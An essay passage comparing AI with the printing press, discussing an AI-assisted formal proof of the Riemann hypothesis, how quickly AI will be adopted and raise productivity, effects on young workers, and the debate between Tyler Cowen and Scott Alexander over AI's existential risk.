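Unlike the printing press, AI now contributes new ideas itself. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs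 on it, and all the steps were valid. In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, a kind of contribution that a printing press could not make.

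These results count against the view that large models only give people access to what others already know. In 2025, Henry Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were still "very far" from the human ability to find out what is true. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi maintained the wider argument in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, writing that such models do worse with anything "genuinely novel". A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years is novel by any ordinary standard. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because mathematicians, unlike historians and politicians, can use a program to check each attempt and discard the failures.

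Earlier in 2026, the historian Dan Cohen wrote in the newsletter Humane Ingenuity that AI was doing what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", solving puzzles people had set, using frameworks people had built. The Riemann hypothesis is also a puzzle set by a person. It is unclear whether the proof contains a new framework, because mathematicians have not yet worked out its main ideas.

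Mathematicians may need a long time to understand the AI's proof. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People know that the hypothesis is true but not why, and nobody can yet teach the proof. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had predicted something close to this. They also expected AI's conclusions to be less certain than those of earlier science, but in this case they were wrong, because a computer can test every step of the proof.

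*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are only the residue. But mathematicians can still come to understand proofs that AI produces. In August, Anthropic described an earlier result that Claude reached while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as a paper, and two mathematicians examined the argument and how it related to previous work.

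The Lean proof is also fixed, unlike chatbot answers. Everyone who downloads it gets the same code, so a reader who suspects an error can point to a line number, as the astronomer in Kraków could point to page 40. A proof checker also rejects false steps, whereas a printing press reproduces any errors in a table. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what Riemann meant. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the day after its release.

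## What printing's slow spread implies for AI

People draw three separate conclusions from the slow spread of printing: that businesses and the public will adopt AI slowly, that its benefits will take years to show in economic figures, and that nobody can predict its long-run effects. The history of printing supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

### Will people adopt AI slowly?

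Printing spread slowly because typecasting was secret, skilled workers were scarce, and equipment and transport were expensive. Most of these barriers don't apply to people who use AI.

**Know-how.** Fifty years after Gutenberg's press appeared, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) likens the press to open-source software, which anyone can copy and improve, and wrongly concludes that every major European city had one by then. Like the early typecasters, AI companies keep the details of their best models secret. This slows their rivals more than their customers, because an accountant can use a model without knowing how it was built, whereas a printer had to make type or buy it from someone who could.

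AI needs very expensive equipment, but the suppliers buy it, so a person who wants to try AI needs only a phone or a laptop. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The supply of chips and electricity could still limit total AI use.

**Transport.** A model's answer reaches Bordeaux as quickly as Mainz. AI companies don't need to set up in every city, as printers did.

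Lack of skill is the one obstacle that AI users clearly share with early printers. Anyone who can type a question can start using a chatbot, but knowing which work to give it and how to check the results is harder.

AI usage figures fit this pattern. Nearly half of American workers were using AI on the job by August 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Firms have moved more slowly. The Productivity Institute, reviewing American figures for the third quarter of 2025, described AI adoption as limited but rising, especially among large firms. The two findings are compatible because an employee can use a chatbot without the employer changing anything.

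### Having AI and reorganising work around it

Suppose an insurer takes ten working days to settle a claim, and its clerks spend one of those days reading and writing. For the other nine, the claim waits for a manager, a doctor's letter or a payment run. If AI does the clerks' part in a minute, the customer still waits nine days. To shorten the wait much further, the insurer has to change who approves claims and how it gets medical records, which may involve lawyers, regulators and other companies.

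Tyler Cowen argues that growth from AI will be slow because of delays like these. At a 2024 conference, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would be "a tough slog, like the printing press, like electricity". He wrote out his reasons in February 2025.

One reason is cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians today as it did in 1800, but it has to pay them modern wages because they could earn as much elsewhere. Industries that cannot raise their productivity therefore become relatively more expensive and tend to take up a growing share of the economy. In May 2026 Cowen estimated that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which together make up 40% to 50% of American GDP, would be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

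A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If half the economy keeps growing at 2% a year, the other half must grow at 18% for the whole to grow at 10%:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%

Another reason is that speeding up one step makes the next one the constraint. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) gives the example of AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new medicines would then depend on how quickly regulators could approve them. Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which one weak part can ruin the whole product, as one bad ingredient did in early printing shops. He expects people to become the weakest part of teams that combine people and AI systems, so that much of a better model's extra intelligence goes to waste.

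Patel objected that AI could supply a thousand times as many workers to every business, including barbershops, and that China had grown at 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 per head. He also pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. The water example shows that knowing how to do something can be the easy part, but it may not apply to rich countries, which already have working institutions and money to invest.

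Cowen forecasts that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, from about 2% to 2.5%. He calls this "very much a guess". Over 30 to 40 years, the extra growth would make the economy 16% to 22% larger than it would otherwise be. That is a big gain, though his prediction to Patel that it would "transform the entire world" might suggest a larger one.

Cowen gave the same estimate in 2024 and in May 2026, even though AI had improved greatly between those dates. This is consistent with his argument, which depends on institutions and not on the ability of the models. When an interviewer in Sana's *Tyler Cowen* asked what would make him raise the estimate to two points or more, he described inefficient institutions rushing to integrate AI.

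Printing is a poor guide to how quickly people will start using AI, but a better one to how long organisations will take to use it well. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years.

### How long before the benefits show?

Nobody knows how long printing took to raise growth, because Dittmar's data give city populations only once a century. The delay was measured for computers, whose benefits did not appear in national productivity figures until the mid-1990s, so they are a better precedent for how long a new technology can take to raise growth.

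AI's effect on American productivity looks similar so far. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An earlier Bureau release put average growth at 2.2% a year since the business cycle began at the end of 2019. Most of those years came before many people used AI at work, so there is no sign yet of an acceleration.

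This is less conclusive because productivity had jumped in the third quarter of 2025, so the latest year began from a high base. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, but single quarters swing widely. The bureau also revises its figures, and it later raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9% to 5.2%.

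GDP is an even worse test of whether AI is useful. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, and AI investment contributed. But a new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later gets much use from it. Similarly, a Venetian merchant who paid for a press in 1470 would have added to the city's spending before it printed a page.

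AI may have reduced employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, however, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

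The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers rely more on what they have learned through practice. If so, AI competes with young workers in the kind of knowledge that printed manuals once gave young merchants.

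The study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller difference. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of the payroll data.

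Nobody could have detected an effect like this in the 1450s. If Mainz workshops had stopped taking on young scribes four years after Gutenberg's first press, we couldn't tell from the surviving population figures, so some of printing's apparent delay may reflect poor records.

### When did the revolution begin?

Any comparison of delays needs a starting date, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer disputes the usual one. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), Palmer says people in Silicon Valley ask whether they have lived through six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. She answers that "we're having one Gutenberg revolution: the computer", and regards the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as stages of it.

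Printing developed in stages. Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, describes bulky Gutenberg Bibles in 1450, pocket-sized books forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers and news riders twenty years after that. She considers generative AI more like the pamphlet or the newspaper than the press.

| Starting point | Years elapsed by 2026 | Equivalent year for printing |
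|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1454 |
| Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | 49 | 1499 |

If we count from 2022, AI is about where printing was when Gutenberg was finishing his Bible, and a long wait for results would be normal. If we count from 1977, much of the wait is over, because people have already bought the devices, built the networks and digitized the records that AI can use. Palmer's view therefore suggests that AI's effects should arrive faster than those of an invention starting from nothing. In 2023, she wrote that "This revolution will be faster" than Gutenberg's.

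Her account explains why AI spread so quickly, but it may understate how much AI differs from earlier stages. The newspaper was a new use for a press that worked much as before, whereas AI can now make discoveries, which personal computers and phones could not do by themselves. Printing can also be made to fit almost any forecast by choosing a different date, which is a reason not to base a timetable for AI on it.

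### If nobody can predict the effects, should society go ahead?

In March 2023 Cowen used printing to argue about AI's risks as well as its speed. His argument, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea what it would bring, and nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI either.
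2. Printing contributed to great harm, including perhaps the religious wars and the influence of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but its benefits were much greater.
3. The long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so avoiding upheaval isn't an option.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may lead instead.
5. Society should therefore "take the plunge".

The claim about foresight is mostly right but too strong. Printed indulgences at first made the press look helpful to the papacy, but some people later saw a threat. Brookings notes that in 1515, two years before Luther's theses, Pope Leo X banned publishing books without the Church's approval. It also quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon: "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." Neither man could have foreseen modern science, but both correctly saw that the Church stood to lose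 from printing.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that uncertainty about AI is not a reason to go ahead with it. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, when the outcome would be extremely uncertain and nobody would find that reassuring.

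Cowen called human extinction from AI a "distant possibility", but he said the same of every other specific future. Alexander replied that listing more possibilities doesn't make any of them less likely. If an alien starship approached Earth, someone could name 99 harmless reasons for its visit, but this would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%. Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

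History also doesn't provide an obvious starting probability that AI will wipe out humanity. One could argue that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began, so the risk is near zero. Alexander answers that early human species produced more intelligent successors about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the risk is near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires the kind of argument about what AI is like that Cowen hoped to avoid.

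Printing is also weak evidence that AI is safe because people can look back only on technologies they survived. Suppose a certain machine destroys one in ten of the civilisations that invent it. Historians in the other nine would all find that it had never killed everyone, just as they would if it were harmless. A record of survival is therefore weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone, and printing never could have. This doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

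Alexander's reply is less effective against Cowen's claim that upheaval is coming anyway. If Cowen is right, the risks of AI have to be compared with the risks of facing other dangers without it. But this doesn't settle how quickly to proceed or what precautions to take, and Cowen supports work on making AI safer. His stated confidence that the good will outweigh the bad is also in tension with his view that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects.

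Cowen also wrote in 2025 that market prices did not suggest investors expected a rapid transformation, and he has since challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that such people have often given optimistic advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, because they expect AI to become very powerful. A bet on extinction would be pointless, since nobody could collect the winnings. Market prices are therefore better evidence about growth than about the risk of catastrophe.

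### Why AI could move faster

The best reason to expect AI to follow a faster course than printing is that it keeps improving while it spreads. Printing technology barely changed between 1500 and 1800, whereas a firm that waits a year to adopt AI gets a far more capable system.

AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as the work of the professionals originally paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high.

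AI can also help with its own adoption, whereas an early press could not train its own pressmen or find customers for its owner. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and explain to the staff how to use it. If an agent can complete a whole project, the human colleagues whom Cowen sees as the weakest part of the team have less to do, which reduces the O-ring problem.

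A score of 41.3% means nearly six projects in ten still fall below the professional standard, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all. Freelance work is also unusually easy to hand over to AI. A client can accept a finished design the day it arrives, while a hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients must first settle who is liable for mistakes, and a drug company must wait to see how patients respond in trials. As the changes become visible, Cowen expects more resistance from people who see the benefits but don't want to live in a different kind of world.

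Economists who expect AI to keep improving rapidly still give weight to these delays. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects only a modest effect on economic growth for a decade or two. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe AI's capabilities are already exploding but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline.

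Even Moll and Imas's baseline implies that AI could add two or three percentage points to growth, several times Cowen's half a point. By comparison, broadband added only about one point to American growth in the late 1990s, as the economist Diane Coyle notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Slow institutions may rule out the most extreme forecasts, but growth could still be much faster than Cowen expects.
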